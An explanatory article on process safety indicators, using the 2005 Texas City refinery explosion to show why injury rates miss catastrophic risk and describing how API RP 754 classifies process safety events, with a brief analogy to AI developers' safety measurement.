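# Leading indicators of organizational safety and the lesson of Texas City

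## What is process safety, and what does a safety indicator measure?

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180 others. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report. A refinery can have a low injury rate and still be at risk of an explosion because most injuries to workers have nothing to do with the processes that can cause one.

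### Process safety and personal safety

*Process safety* is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from what a plant processes, such as a fire that starts when flammable liquid escapes from a corroded pipe. *Personal safety* is the prevention of injuries to individuals from falls, vehicles, tools and similar everyday hazards. After the Texas City accident, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former U.S. Secretary of State James A. Baker III. The panel stressed that a process accident can kill many people at once and endanger those who live nearby, while a slip or a vehicle accident mainly affects one worker.

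Under the definitions in *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, an injury at a plant is a process safety event only if the process was involved. If a worker falls from a ladder beside a chemical reactor and misses a day of work, the fall counts only if a chemical release caused it. A fire in an office building on refinery land does not count, because no process was involved.

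Most process accidents involve a *loss of containment*, which is an unplanned or uncontrolled release of material from the equipment that should hold it, such as a tank, pipe or reactor. CCPS applies the term even to steam and compressed air, which are neither toxic nor flammable but can still hurt people when they escape. CCPS sums up the aim of a process safety program as "keep it in the pipes".

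Other industries easily keep the two kinds of safety apart. Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, gives the example of airlines. Baggage handlers strain their backs and cabin crew burn their hands, but nobody in the business would take the figures for such injuries as evidence about how safely an airline's aircraft fly. Hopkins, a sociologist who has studied several industrial disasters, finds that refineries and gas plants have more than once mistaken injury figures for evidence of process safety.

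### Barriers and the Swiss cheese model

A *barrier* is any device, procedure or check meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. A plant normally has several against each serious hazard. Take a distillation tower, a tall column that separates a liquid mixture by heating it, and the danger that operators will pump in too much liquid. A gauge shows them the level. An alarm sounds if the level climbs too high. A written procedure sets out the steps for starting the tower, and a supervisor checks that the operators follow them. If the pressure rises all the same, relief valves open and send the contents to a flare, a burner that destroys flammable vapor before it can collect into a cloud. The plant can also keep people who have no work there away from the tower while it starts up, so that fewer would die if everything else failed. (The Texas City explosion began with an overfilled tower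 whose relief valves discharged to a stack without a flare.)

The best-known picture of this arrangement is the psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its holes are faults, such as an alarm that does not sound, a procedure that nobody follows, or an operator who was never trained. Every slice has some holes, and they open, close and move as equipment wears out and staff come and go. When a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, another slice usually stops it. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and the hazard gets through.

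A plant can therefore run for years with serious faults and no visible harm, because the remaining barriers hold. Companies can look for those faults before an accident happens. Hopkins describes the failure of a barrier in normal operation as a near miss of some degree, since the hazard has got through part of the defenses and brought the plant closer to disaster. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, based its 2006 guide to process safety indicators on the same idea and advised companies to look for the holes in each barrier separately.

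The protection a row of barriers gives depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose a tower has three barriers, and each fails on one in ten of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one occasion in 1,000. Now suppose one maintenance budget covers all three, and the company neglects maintenance a tenth of the time. Each barrier fails on 55 percent of occasions during the neglect and on 5 percent the rest of the time. Each still fails one time in ten on average, but all three now fail together about one time in 60. A manager who looked only at each barrier's average failure rate would see no difference between the two cases.

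This is one reason accident investigators look at the organization as well as the equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that organizational causes linked the many failures at Texas City and extended beyond the unit that exploded.

### The recordable injury rate

The figure BP's managers had presented was a *recordable injury rate*, which is the number of work injuries above a set severity per 200,000 hours worked. American employers calculate it with a standard formula.

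Recordable injury rate = (recordable cases × 200,000) / hours worked

The constant makes companies of different sizes comparable, since 100 people who work 40 hours a week for 50 weeks put in 200,000 hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* works through the case of an imaginary manufacturer with 200 employees, who worked 400,000 hours in a year and had 7 recordable injuries and illnesses:

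(7 × 200,000) / 400,000 = 3.5

The company therefore had 3.5 cases per 100 full-time workers that year. In the same example, the average for manufacturers of its type and size is 6.5, so the company looks safer than most of its peers.

Whether a case is "recordable" depends mainly on what happened to the person. *Forms for Recording Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses*, from the U.S. workplace safety regulator OSHA, require employers to make an entry when a worker loses consciousness, misses days of work, moves to lighter duties or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. A cracked bone or punctured eardrum always counts, but a bandage, tetanus shot or drained blister doesn't because it is only first aid. Each recordable case adds one to the total, whether it is a broken toe or a severe burn.

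Agencies differ on whether the injury rate should include deaths. OSHA has employers include them in the total, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics tells employers to count only nonfatal cases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the rate that BP used as one that excludes fatalities. A rate calculated this way can improve in a year when workers die at the site.

The formula does not include the condition of the plant. A worker who sprains an ankle in the parking lot and stays home for two days may add a case, but a large cloud of flammable vapor that drifts away without igniting or hurting anyone does not. Hopkins notes that personal safety hazards cause most injuries and deaths at work, so injury statistics mostly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. The rate is a reasonable measure of that, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board agreed that companies should keep tracking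 it.

### What an indicator is

An *indicator* is a countable proxy for something that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a refinery will explode next year. Managers can count leaks, alarms that fail when tested, or overdue inspections, but these counts are useful only if they rise and fall with the danger. The recordable injury rate is also an indicator, and a fairly direct one for personal safety.

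According to CCPS, two trained people who use a usable indicator to measure the same event should get the same result. Definitions should be the same across the company, because otherwise comparisons between sites mean little. CCPS also asks that an indicator be independent of pressure to achieve a particular outcome, and that someone act when a figure falls outside the desired range.

Even an everyday term like "fire" needs a long definition before people can count fires. When the Baker Panel recommended that BP count its fires, it had to define the term. According to Hopkins, the panel's definition included soot on the inside of a distillation tower, a burning scaffold board in a process unit and a shorted 120-volt switch, but excluded a fire in an office trash can.

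The events must also be frequent enough to yield a rate. A regulator can follow the death rate across a whole industry because deaths occur every year, which makes the trend informative. A single site may go many years without a death, so neither those years nor one fatality can show whether the site is getting safer. Hopkins calls this difficulty a "zoom effect". Catastrophic explosions are even rarer than deaths, so managers at one plant have to count something that happens more often and earlier in the chain of events, such as losses of containment. If those are also too rare, they have to move further back, to the inspections and tests that keep the barriers in order. Hopkins advises going back only as far as necessary, since an event close to the accident is a better measure of the danger than an activity far from it.

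Because process accidents are rare, a clean record is also hard to interpret. The Baker Panel warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and that it can make people complacent.

Some of the most valuable warnings never become indicators. Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an excellent injury record before an explosion there. Part of the plant had become abnormally cold before the explosion, and Hopkins argues that the company should have treated this as a warning. But the event was so peculiar that nobody would have thought to track it as an indicator, and a company that attends only to its indicators will miss events like it.

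People who work on safety usually divide indicators into leading and lagging ones. Roughly, a *lagging indicator*, such as the number of fires last year, measures failures that have already occurred. A *leading indicator*, such as the share of equipment inspections completed on time, measures whether barriers and safety work are in good order before an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeats a common comparison of a company that relies on lagging indicators alone to a driver who watches only the rear-view mirror. The boundary between the two types is disputed. For example, the Board lists near misses as lagging indicators, while CCPS allows that they may be either.

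### Organizational safety

*Organizational safety* is the degree to which a company finds, reports and repairs its own weaknesses, such as worn-out barriers. It depends on people and how their work is organized, so two refineries with identical equipment can differ widely in it. The idea draws on what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, following James Reason, calls a reporting culture and a learning culture. In a reporting culture, staff tell managers about errors and near misses. In a learning culture, managers analyze these reports, share the lessons and fix the problems promptly.

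The Board found both lacking at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. The plant's computers recorded those readings, but operators did not report them and managers did not review them. Eight earlier incidents had involved the vent system from which the liquid escaped in 2005. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, and three appeared in no BP database. Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion also heard many stories of dangerous conditions that persisted after workers had pointed them out, because "the unit cannot come down now".

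A company can easily introduce a form for reporting near misses, but people will not fill it in if they expect to be blamed. Reason's remedy, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board endorsed, is a "just culture", in which the company protects those who report and reserves punishment for reckless or otherwise egregious conduct. A company learns of most near misses only when somebody reports them, so a fall in the number may mean that the plant is safer or that staff have stopped reporting. The company cannot tell which from the count alone, and the two explanations call for opposite responses.

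Organizational safety is also the part of the Texas City case most likely to apply elsewhere. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, citing Hopkins's earlier work, observed that the technical causes of catastrophic accidents vary widely, while the organizational failures behind them can be very similar. It modeled its inquiry on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, even though shuttles and refineries have little in common. AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar problem. The worst accidents they might cause would also be too rare for counting them to be a useful measure, so managers and outsiders would have to judge the danger from indirect measures. A developer could report good figures on everyday faults while its defenses against a catastrophic failure decayed, as BP's did.

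## Why does a low injury rate say so little about the risk of catastrophe?

BP's injury rate was a poor guide to the danger at Texas City for two separate reasons. First, most injuries come from everyday hazards outside the refining process. Second, catastrophes are so rare that a plant could count its own perfectly for decades and still learn almost nothing from the count. Managers who notice only how rare catastrophes are will look for something more frequent to count, and injury data are readily available.

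### Where injuries come from

Suppose a refinery records 100 injuries over several years, 98 from falls, vehicles and tools and two from releases of hot or flammable material. Its managers then run a safety campaign on ladders, driving and gloves, which halves the 98 to 49. Over the same period, maintenance slips and injuries from releases double from two to four. The total drops from 100 to 53. Even with accurate reporting, the injury rate has improved by almost half while the process has become about twice as dangerous.

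Real plants have the same imbalance between recordable injuries and chemical accidents. A 2007 working paper by Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, later published as the journal article *Linking OII and RMP data* (2008), studied 1,086 American facilities that store large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The facilities averaged 404 full-time workers and 3.42 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 workers a year. A facility with those averages would record about 70 cases in five years. Between 1996 and 2000, only about one facility in eleven reported any chemical accident that injured someone.

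The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites the process safety expert Trevor Kletz, who wrote that many of the accidents he described happened at companies with very low rates of lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work), and that these low rates had made people complacent.

The Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, was one such case. An explosion there in 1998 killed two men and cost industry an estimated AU$1.3 billion, according to *Lessons from Longford*, a University of Aberdeen notice for a lecture by Hopkins. The fire damaged pipes at a major junction, all three gas plants on the site had to shut down, and Melbourne lost its gas supply for two weeks, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers.

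Esso, which ran the plant, measured safety by its lost-time injury rate, which was extraordinarily low. Hopkins (2003) traced much of the accident to the absence of engineers from the site. Without engineers, the operators had too little supervision and coped with recurring problems by routinely running the plant with alarms sounding. They stopped treating the alarms as signs of danger. The accident began when an operator set a bypass valve incorrectly. When a heat exchanger became extremely cold, no engineer was there to warn against letting warm oil back into it, and the exchanger failed.

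Nothing in this sequence had to injure anyone before the exchanger failed. Operators can ignore an alarm for years without anyone getting hurt, so Esso's injury rate could stay excellent as the plant's defenses weakened. The official inquiry, a Royal Commission, blamed Esso and not the operators. Hopkins's book on the accident, *Lessons from Longford* (2000), lists ignored warning signs, deficient auditing and too little attention to hazards among the causes, none of which appears in an injury count.

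Airlines don't confuse injury rates with the risk of a crash because baggage handling and flying are so visibly different. At a gas plant, the operator who might trip on a stairway is often the same person who watches the pressure gauges, which may be why managers there more easily confuse the risk of injury with the risk of catastrophe.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many managers also had a seemingly scientific reason to expect injuries and disasters to rise and fall together. It came from Herbert Heinrich, an American who studied industrial accidents in the 1920s and 1930s. He worked with around 1,500 organizations and concluded that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injure nobody, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety trainers draw this ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the tip and the 300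 injury-free accidents at the base.

Hollnagel (2015), a safety researcher who considers the fixed ratio one of his field's myths, dates the first version of the diagram to 1929. Frank Bird's later, larger version drew on 1,753,498 reported accidents in 21 groups of industries. For every major injury, Bird found 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no loss. He argued that concentrating on the few serious cases was foolish when the other incidents offered so much more to learn from.

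That advice is sensible as far as it goes, but it is a mistake to infer from it that shrinking the base of the triangle will shrink the tip. Hopkins, in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, credits the safety scientist Andrew Hale with showing where the mistake came from. Hale argued in 2001 that many commentators had wrongly read the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. According to Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle*, Hale still finds the triangle useful in some ways but denies that minor and major accidents have the same causes. He advised working out how a major disaster could happen and concentrating on the incidents that could lead to one.

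The mistake is easier to see if each hazard has its own triangle. Falls on stairs produce many bruises, some fractures and very few deaths. Releases of flammable vapor usually injure nobody, but the one at Texas City killed 15 people. If a company combines all its accidents in one triangle, the base consists almost entirely of falls, cuts and strains. Fewer sprained ankles may well mean fewer deaths from falls, since a sprain and a fatal fall can begin with the same loose step. But the base of the triangle for the Texas City explosion was the series of earlier startups in which liquid rose above the range of the tower's gauge, and none of those would have appeared in an injury count.

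Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports two objections to Heinrich's figures from Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and longtime critic of Heinrich: Heinrich changed the ratio between editions of his book without explanation, and his original files no longer exist, so nobody can check his work. Even an accurate ratio would not show that fewer accidents mean equivalently fewer severe injuries, a belief that Manuele (2017) lists as one of two myths the profession should give up. A ratio only describes how past accidents divided by severity, and it can change as soon as a company works on one hazard and neglects another, as the imaginary refinery did.

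### What ten clean years can show

If injuries are the wrong thing to count, a manager might look at the plant's record of catastrophes directly. Suppose a plant can expect one catastrophe every 50 years on average, and that the chance is the same every year. The probability of getting through *t* years without one is then

P(no catastrophe) = e^(−*t*/50)

If a plant averages one catastrophe every 50 years, its probability of going ten years without one is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent. At a plant where neglect has doubled the risk to one every 25 years, the probability is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so both plants will probably go a decade without a catastrophe.

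A clean record does provide a little information. If someone starts out thinking the two risk levels are equally likely, ten clean years should raise their probability for the lower one to about 55 percent. It would take about 150 clean years to produce fairly strong evidence, meaning a record 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. That is too long for managers to wait, and the plant's equipment, staff and owners would change many times in the meantime.

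Hopkins's "zoom effect" is that a whole industry can have a meaningful rate even when a single site does not. By his figure, well over 10,000 miners died each year in Chinese coal mines. He argues that if the mines held more safety audits and the death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, each with an average of one catastrophe every 50 years. The expected total is 20 catastrophes in a decade, or 40 if the risk doubles at every plant. Chance typically moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so a regulator would very probably notice the doubling. But if the risk doubled at only one plant, the expected total would rise to just 20.2, and the industry's figures would not show which plant had become more dangerous.

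Managers at Texas City did have something frequent enough to count. Recorded losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The usual first test of a change like this treats the counts as Poisson, which means that each release happens independently of the others and at a steady average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, its typical distance from its average, is the square root of that average. For the difference between two years it is

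√(399 + 607) ≈ 32

The rise of 208 is about 6.6 times as large. Chance alone would produce a rise that large in far fewer than one in a million comparisons, so two years of release data gave a much clearer signal than a century without a catastrophe could.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that releases are independent. One corroded pipe may leak repeatedly, and a cold night or a difficult startup may cause several leaks at once. If releases came in batches of four, the standard deviation would double and the rise would amount to 3.3 standard deviations, which is still hard to attribute to chance. The batches would have to average about 11 before the rise fell below two standard deviations. A change in reporting would be harder to rule out. If staff had begun to log small leaks that they used to ignore, the count would have risen with no change in the plant. No calculation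 on the totals could detect that, so managers would have had to ask why the number had gone up.

Release counts and injury rates are both lagging indicators, because they count events that have already happened. Hopkins points out that the Baker Panel at times blamed BP for relying on lagging indicators, when the problem with the injury rate was that it measured personal safety rather than process safety. The panel's own main proposal was also a lagging indicator, a count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

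Injury rates can also be noisy measures of personal safety. The imaginary manufacturer with 200 employees and 7 recordable cases had a rate of 3.5. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of a count of 7 is about 2.6, so 4 or 10 cases in a year would be unremarkable, and the rate could move between 2 and 5 with no change in safety. The recordable injury rate is also called the total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. The Construction Safety Research Alliance's *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* analyzed 17 years of data and concluded that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. It advised against using the rate to compare companies, projects or teams in nearly all practical circumstances.

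### Do injury rates and chemical accidents go together?

Before 2007, views on whether a low injury rate meant a low risk of catastrophe rested mostly on conviction. Some practitioners believed that a company careful about ladders would also be careful about pressure vessels, because both kinds of care come from the same culture. Hopkins and others doubted it. Elliott and colleagues thought that neither side had backed its view with data, so they matched injury records from OSHA with records of chemical accidents that companies had to report to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of their 1,086 facilities, 95 had an accident that injured someone. A second, overlapping group of 53 had an accident that killed someone, harmed the environment, forced people to evacuate or shelter, or did at least $100,000 of damage.

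In the raw comparison, the 53 facilities with the more damaging accidents had a lower average injury rate than the rest, 2.62 against 3.46. The mix of industries explained this difference. Poultry processors have many injuries but relatively small chemical hazards, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large hazards.

Elliott and colleagues therefore gave each facility a hazard score and compared facilities with similar scores. For every regulated chemical on the site, they divided the largest quantity in stock by the threshold at which EPA's rules apply, and took the base-2 logarithm of the result:

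Hazard score = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest quantity / threshold)

A facility with one chemical at eight times its threshold scores 3, and each further doubling adds 1. EPA sets lower thresholds for more dangerous chemicals, so the score reflects both the amount of a chemical and how toxic or flammable it is.

After this adjustment, the study found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either group of accidents. Facilities with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt people, but if no relationship existed, chance would still produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in seven (p = 0.14). The researchers found no support for the idea that a low injury rate indicates a low risk of chemical accidents, and limited support for the idea that a high rate indicates a high risk.

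The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, though. If the half of the facilities with the higher injury rates really had one and a half times as many damaging accidents as the other half, the 53 cases would divide about 32 to 21 on average. That gap of 11 is not much larger than the 7 or so that chance typically produces. By this rough calculation, an ordinary significance test would miss the difference about two times in three. Most of the accidents were also far from catastrophic, since only three facilities had one that killed anybody.

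There is little later evidence. A literature review by Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, found little published empirical research on process safety indicators of any kind. The Construction Safety Research Alliance found no discernible association between the recordable injury rate and fatalities, but deaths at work, like injuries, come mostly from personal safety hazards, so this is only indirect evidence about explosions.

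Underreporting may also hide a relationship between nonfatal injuries and deaths. CDC's *Measuring Workplace Risks across States* discusses an apparent negative correlation between fatal and nonfatal injury rates across American states. One possible reason is that some states make injured workers wait seven days for compensation, which probably discourages them from reporting an injury or taking time off. Deaths are much harder to leave out of the record. A low injury rate may therefore reflect underreporting as well as safety, and any underreporting also distorts comparisons based on that rate.

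Individual cases give a stronger reason not to call occupational and process safety unrelated. Clay, Garcia and colleagues (2020), most of them engineers at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, read accident records from the regulator's database for *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*. In one case, a worker fell from the roof of a chemical factory, an accident with no obvious lesson for process safety. In another, about 2,000 liters of strong alcohol escaped through a broken sight glass (a window in the piping) at a whisky distillery, injuring nobody.

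Another record did combine the two. Two workers went to investigate a chlorine alarm without breathing protection, and the gas damaged their lungs badly enough to keep them off work. Pumps and seals had failed, and chlorine had flowed backward through the water piping and out of a tank's overflow. None of the company's several hazard analyses had identified that route. The company argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been hurt. The regulator rejected the argument, but it might never have learned of the leak without the injuries.

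An injury record can therefore contain an important warning about the process, but that warning is lost in the injury rate, where the chlorine leak counts as two cases, just as two sprained ankles would. Clay and colleagues also observe that badly managed organizations tend to manage many things badly, and that decisions about money and staff affect both personal and process safety.

No one has shown that minor and major accidents are unrelated, so Marriott, a critic of the triangle who sees few if any causal links between them, goes further than the evidence allows. A very high injury rate may be a mild warning about the process too, since some of its causes, such as poor supervision, can affect both. A low rate gives no comparable reassurance, because managers can achieve it by controlling everyday hazards or discouraging reports, neither of which prevents a release of flammable liquid.

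### How OSHA chose which plants to inspect

OSHA had reason to know this well before 2005. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA's report on the accident found that the petrochemical industry had lower injury rates than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. *Industry Accident History*, a chapter of that report, described such explosions as rare events with potentially catastrophic consequences. OSHA concluded that it needed another way to set its priorities and promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account.

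OSHA wrote a process safety regulation, which took effect in 1992, and planned to enforce it with inspections that could last weeks or months. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted only nine such planned inspections by federal OSHA between 1995 and March 2005, in eight industries with about 2,800 facilities. None was at an oil refinery. State agencies carried out 48 more, six of them at refineries. Federal inspectors also made 77 unplanned visits after events such as accidents and complaints, but these were usually shorter and narrower.

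The Texas City refinery's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, so a regulator that chose sites to inspect by their high injury rates had no reason to go there. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but OSHA made no planned inspection that year. Its only planned process safety inspection of the site was in 1998, under a local program. Over the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties from the refinery. Afterwards it found more than 300 willful violations and fined BP over $21 million. Many of the violations concerned the process safety regulation, in force since 1992.

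The Board concluded that OSHA's national focus on workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rare but catastrophic accidents. That focus cannot be the whole explanation, because refineries were already on the agency's list for comprehensive inspections. OSHA also lacked qualified inspectors. An official in its Houston South office told the Board that the United States had only one fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. Britain had 105 inspectors for its high-hazard sites and inspected each of its nine refineries every year, in visits that took 80 to 150 days.

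Because OSHA had so few inspectors, it mattered more which plants they inspected. The Board recommended that OSHA identify the most dangerous plants from indicators of process safety, such as the share of corrective actions a company had resolved, and from the accident and hazard information that EPA already collected. Plants can be compared this way only if companies count the same things in the same way, so the Board asked the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard.

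## How does API RP 754 count process safety events?

In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association of the American oil and gas industry, published Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754). This was the national standard that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had asked for. RP 754 sorts indicators into four tiers. The most harmful releases go in Tier 1 and lesser ones in Tier 2. Tier 3 covers events that tested a barrier but did less harm than that, such as a pressure rise that forced a relief valve open. Tier 4 covers measures of routine safety work, such as the share of inspections done on time. Before RP 754, according to slides from API (2024), the industry had no standardized way to tell whether its process safety was improving.

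### From a recommendation to a fourth edition

In a March 2007 recommendation, the CSB jointly asked API and the United Steelworkers for leading and lagging indicators that companies would report publicly nationwide, and for other indicators to use inside individual plants. At a 2012 CSB hearing, Manuel Gomez, the agency's director of recommendations, compared the public reports to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal program that publishes companies' releases of toxic substances to encourage them to release less.

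The CSB wanted the standard to go through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that checks whether a drafting committee followed fair procedures. Gomez explained that ANSI does not judge the technical content. Its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into regulations.

API published a second edition in 2016, a third in 2021 and a fourth on August 6, 2026. According to API (2026), the fourth edition has cost thresholds that match inflation, a better assessment of how hazardous different releases are, and clearer definitions. The announcement doesn't give the new dollar amounts, so the criteria below come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), which explains the third edition. API also used the third edition to collect the latest industry figures, for 2025.

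### What puts a release in Tier 1 or Tier 2

A loss of containment counts as a Tier 1 event if its consequences meet at least one of the Tier 1 criteria below, and as a Tier 2 event if they meet only Tier 2 criteria.

| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that keeps the person off work after the day it happens | Any other recordable injury |
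| Injury to anyone else | Death or hospital admission | No criterion |
| Effect on the community | Officially declared evacuation or order to shelter indoors | No criterion |
| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more |
| Unignited release within any one hour | At least the Tier 1 threshold for the material | At least the Tier 2 threshold |
| Discharge through a pressure-relief system, or an emission above permitted limits | At least the Tier 1 threshold, plus one further consequence | At least the Tier 2 threshold, plus one further consequence |

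Direct cost covers repairs and cleanup but leaves out fines and lost production, which can be far larger. For Tier 2, some companies skip the estimate and assume that any damage that needs repair costs at least $2,500.

Relief systems have their own rule because engineers design them to release material safely when pressure gets too high. A large discharge counts only if liquid falls to the ground, the material reaches a potentially unsafe place, people on site have to evacuate or take shelter, or officials take a measure such as closing a road. The discharge at Texas City would have qualified for Tier 1 on several criteria.

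The quantity thresholds depend on how dangerous the material is. API divides materials into eight categories, and companies may classify them using either transport rules or the United Nations system for labeling chemicals. The table lists the main materials in each category. *Flash point* is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite when a flame or spark is present.

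| Category | Main materials | Tier 1, outdoors | Tier 1, indoors | Tier 2, outdoors | Tier 2, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases and vapors most toxic to inhale, such as phosgene | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| 2 | Next most toxic, such as chlorine | 25 kg | 2.5 kg | 2.5 kg | 1.25 kg |
| 3 | Less toxic, such as sulfur dioxide | 100 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg | 5 kg |
| 4 | Least toxic of the inhalation hazards | 200 kg | 20 kg | 20 kg | 10 kg |
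| 5 | Flammable gases, and liquids that boil at or below 35 °C with a flash point below 23 °C | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| 6 | Other liquids with a flash point below 23 °C, and most crude oil | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| 7 | Liquids with a flash point from 23 to 60 °C, and heavy crude oil | 2,000 kg | 200 kg | 200 kg | 100 kg |
| 8 | Liquids with a flash point above 60 and up to 93 °C, released below that temperature, and strong acids and alkalis | None | None | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |

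Indoor thresholds are lower because walls confine the vapor and make it harder for people to escape. The first edition set the Tier 1 indoor threshold at half the outdoor one. The drafting committee later cut it to a tenth of the outdoor threshold. Its vice-chair, Kelly Keim, writes in Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) that the committee made the change after computer models of spreading vapor showed that such small indoor releases could be as serious as the larger outdoor ones, even in well-ventilated buildings.

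### One leak, classified several ways

Suppose a pump seal fails outdoors at a refinery, and hexane escapes at 30 kilograms a minute until operators shut off the pump 40 minutes later. Nobody is hurt and nothing ignites. Hexane boils at about 69 °C and has a flash point far below 23 °C, so it belongs in category 6. The leak released 1,200 kilograms within an hour, which is above the Tier 1 threshold of 1,000 kilograms, so this is a Tier 1 event.

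If the operators had shut off the pump after 10 minutes, 300 kilograms would have escaped, which is below the Tier 1 threshold but above the 100-kilogram threshold for Tier 2. After two minutes, 60 kilograms would have escaped, too little for either tier, and the refinery could have recorded the leak in Tier 3. If the pump had been inside a building, 60 kilograms would have been enough for Tier 2. If it had been pumping chlorine outdoors, 60 kilograms would have been more than twice the Tier 1 threshold.

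Because of the one-hour limit, a slow leak can release a large amount without reaching Tier 1 or Tier 2. A seal that lost 90 kilograms of hexane an hour for a week would release about 15,000 kilograms, more than 12 times as much as the 40-minute leak. The quantity alone would not qualify it for either tier, because no single hour reaches 100 kilograms. The limit makes some sense for explosions, since vapor that escapes slowly has more time to disperse. But a week-long leak is also evidence that nobody found it or nobody fixed it, and the two public tiers would not include it.

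Chance affects the classification too. If the two-minute leak splashed a worker who stayed home the next day, it would move from Tier 3 to Tier 1. A burst hot-water pipe that scalded someone badly enough to miss a day of work would also be in Tier 1, while a 900-kilogram cloud of hexane vapor that drifted away harmlessly would be in Tier 2. The cloud is much closer to what happened at Texas City. The injury criteria therefore give RP 754 a little of the recordable injury rate's weakness, although RP 754 excludes falls and vehicle accidents unrelated to a release.

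### Rates and severity points

To compare sites of different sizes, companies turn the counts into rates with the same constant that American employers use for injuries:

Tier 1 rate = (Tier 1 events × 200,000) / total hours worked

If a refinery's 800 full-time workers put in 1.6 million hours in a year and it had two Tier 1 events, its Tier 1 rate would be 0.25. The Tier 2 rate works the same way. The hours include contractors' work but exclude major construction projects, which would otherwise add many hours for a year or two and make the rate look better.

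Hours worked are an imperfect denominator for process safety. If two refineries have identical equipment and the same number of leaks, the one with half as many workers will have twice the rate. API chose hours because companies already record them and because it considered alternatives, such as the quantity of oil processed, a worse compromise. According to Chemical Processing, the committee later checked several years of data and found that other denominators gave substantially the same results.

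A rate gives every Tier 1 event the same weight, whether it is a spill just over the threshold or an explosion that kills 15 people. To tell them apart, companies also score each event's severity by adding up points from five categories.

| Points | Harm to people | Fire or explosion damage | Size of release, in multiples of the Tier 1 threshold | Community | Off-site cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
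| 1 | Recordable injury to a worker | $100,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 | Sheltering or evacuation for under 3 hours | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | Worker misses a day, or an outsider needs more than first aid | $1 million to $10 million | 3 to 9 | Sheltering for over 3 hours, or evacuation for 3 to 24 hours | $1 million to $10 million |
| 9 | One worker killed, or one outsider admitted to hospital | $10 million to $100 million | 9 to 27 | Evacuation for 24 to 48 hours | $10 million to $100 million |
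| 27 | Several workers killed, one outsider killed, or several admitted to hospital | $100 million or more | 27 or more | Evacuation for over 48 hours | $100 million or more |

The 1,200-kilogram hexane leak is 1.2 times the threshold, so it scores 1 point. If it had also injured a worker who then missed a day of work, it would score 4. A spill that stays within the containment wall around a tank can score 0, because only material that gets past such walls adds points for size. The maximum score is 135, or 108 for a fire or explosion, because companies do not score the size of the release in those cases.

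The scale does not distinguish between accidents at its top level. An explosion that killed two workers would score the same 27 points for harm to people as one that killed 15. API also warns that a higher total does not mean a worse event, and that equal points in two categories do not mean equivalent consequences. But adding the points together counts one worker's death the same as $10 million of fire damage, which is hard to reconcile with that warning.

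CCPS published a severity index before API did, and the first edition of RP 754 only referred readers to it. The second edition included its own version, which the committee decided to make optional, and the third edition required it. Most Tier 1 events are minor by this measure. *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Tier 1 events among members of the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, scored 3 points or fewer. A Tier 1 rate could therefore fall substantially without any change in the number of severe accidents.

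### Why companies choose their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators

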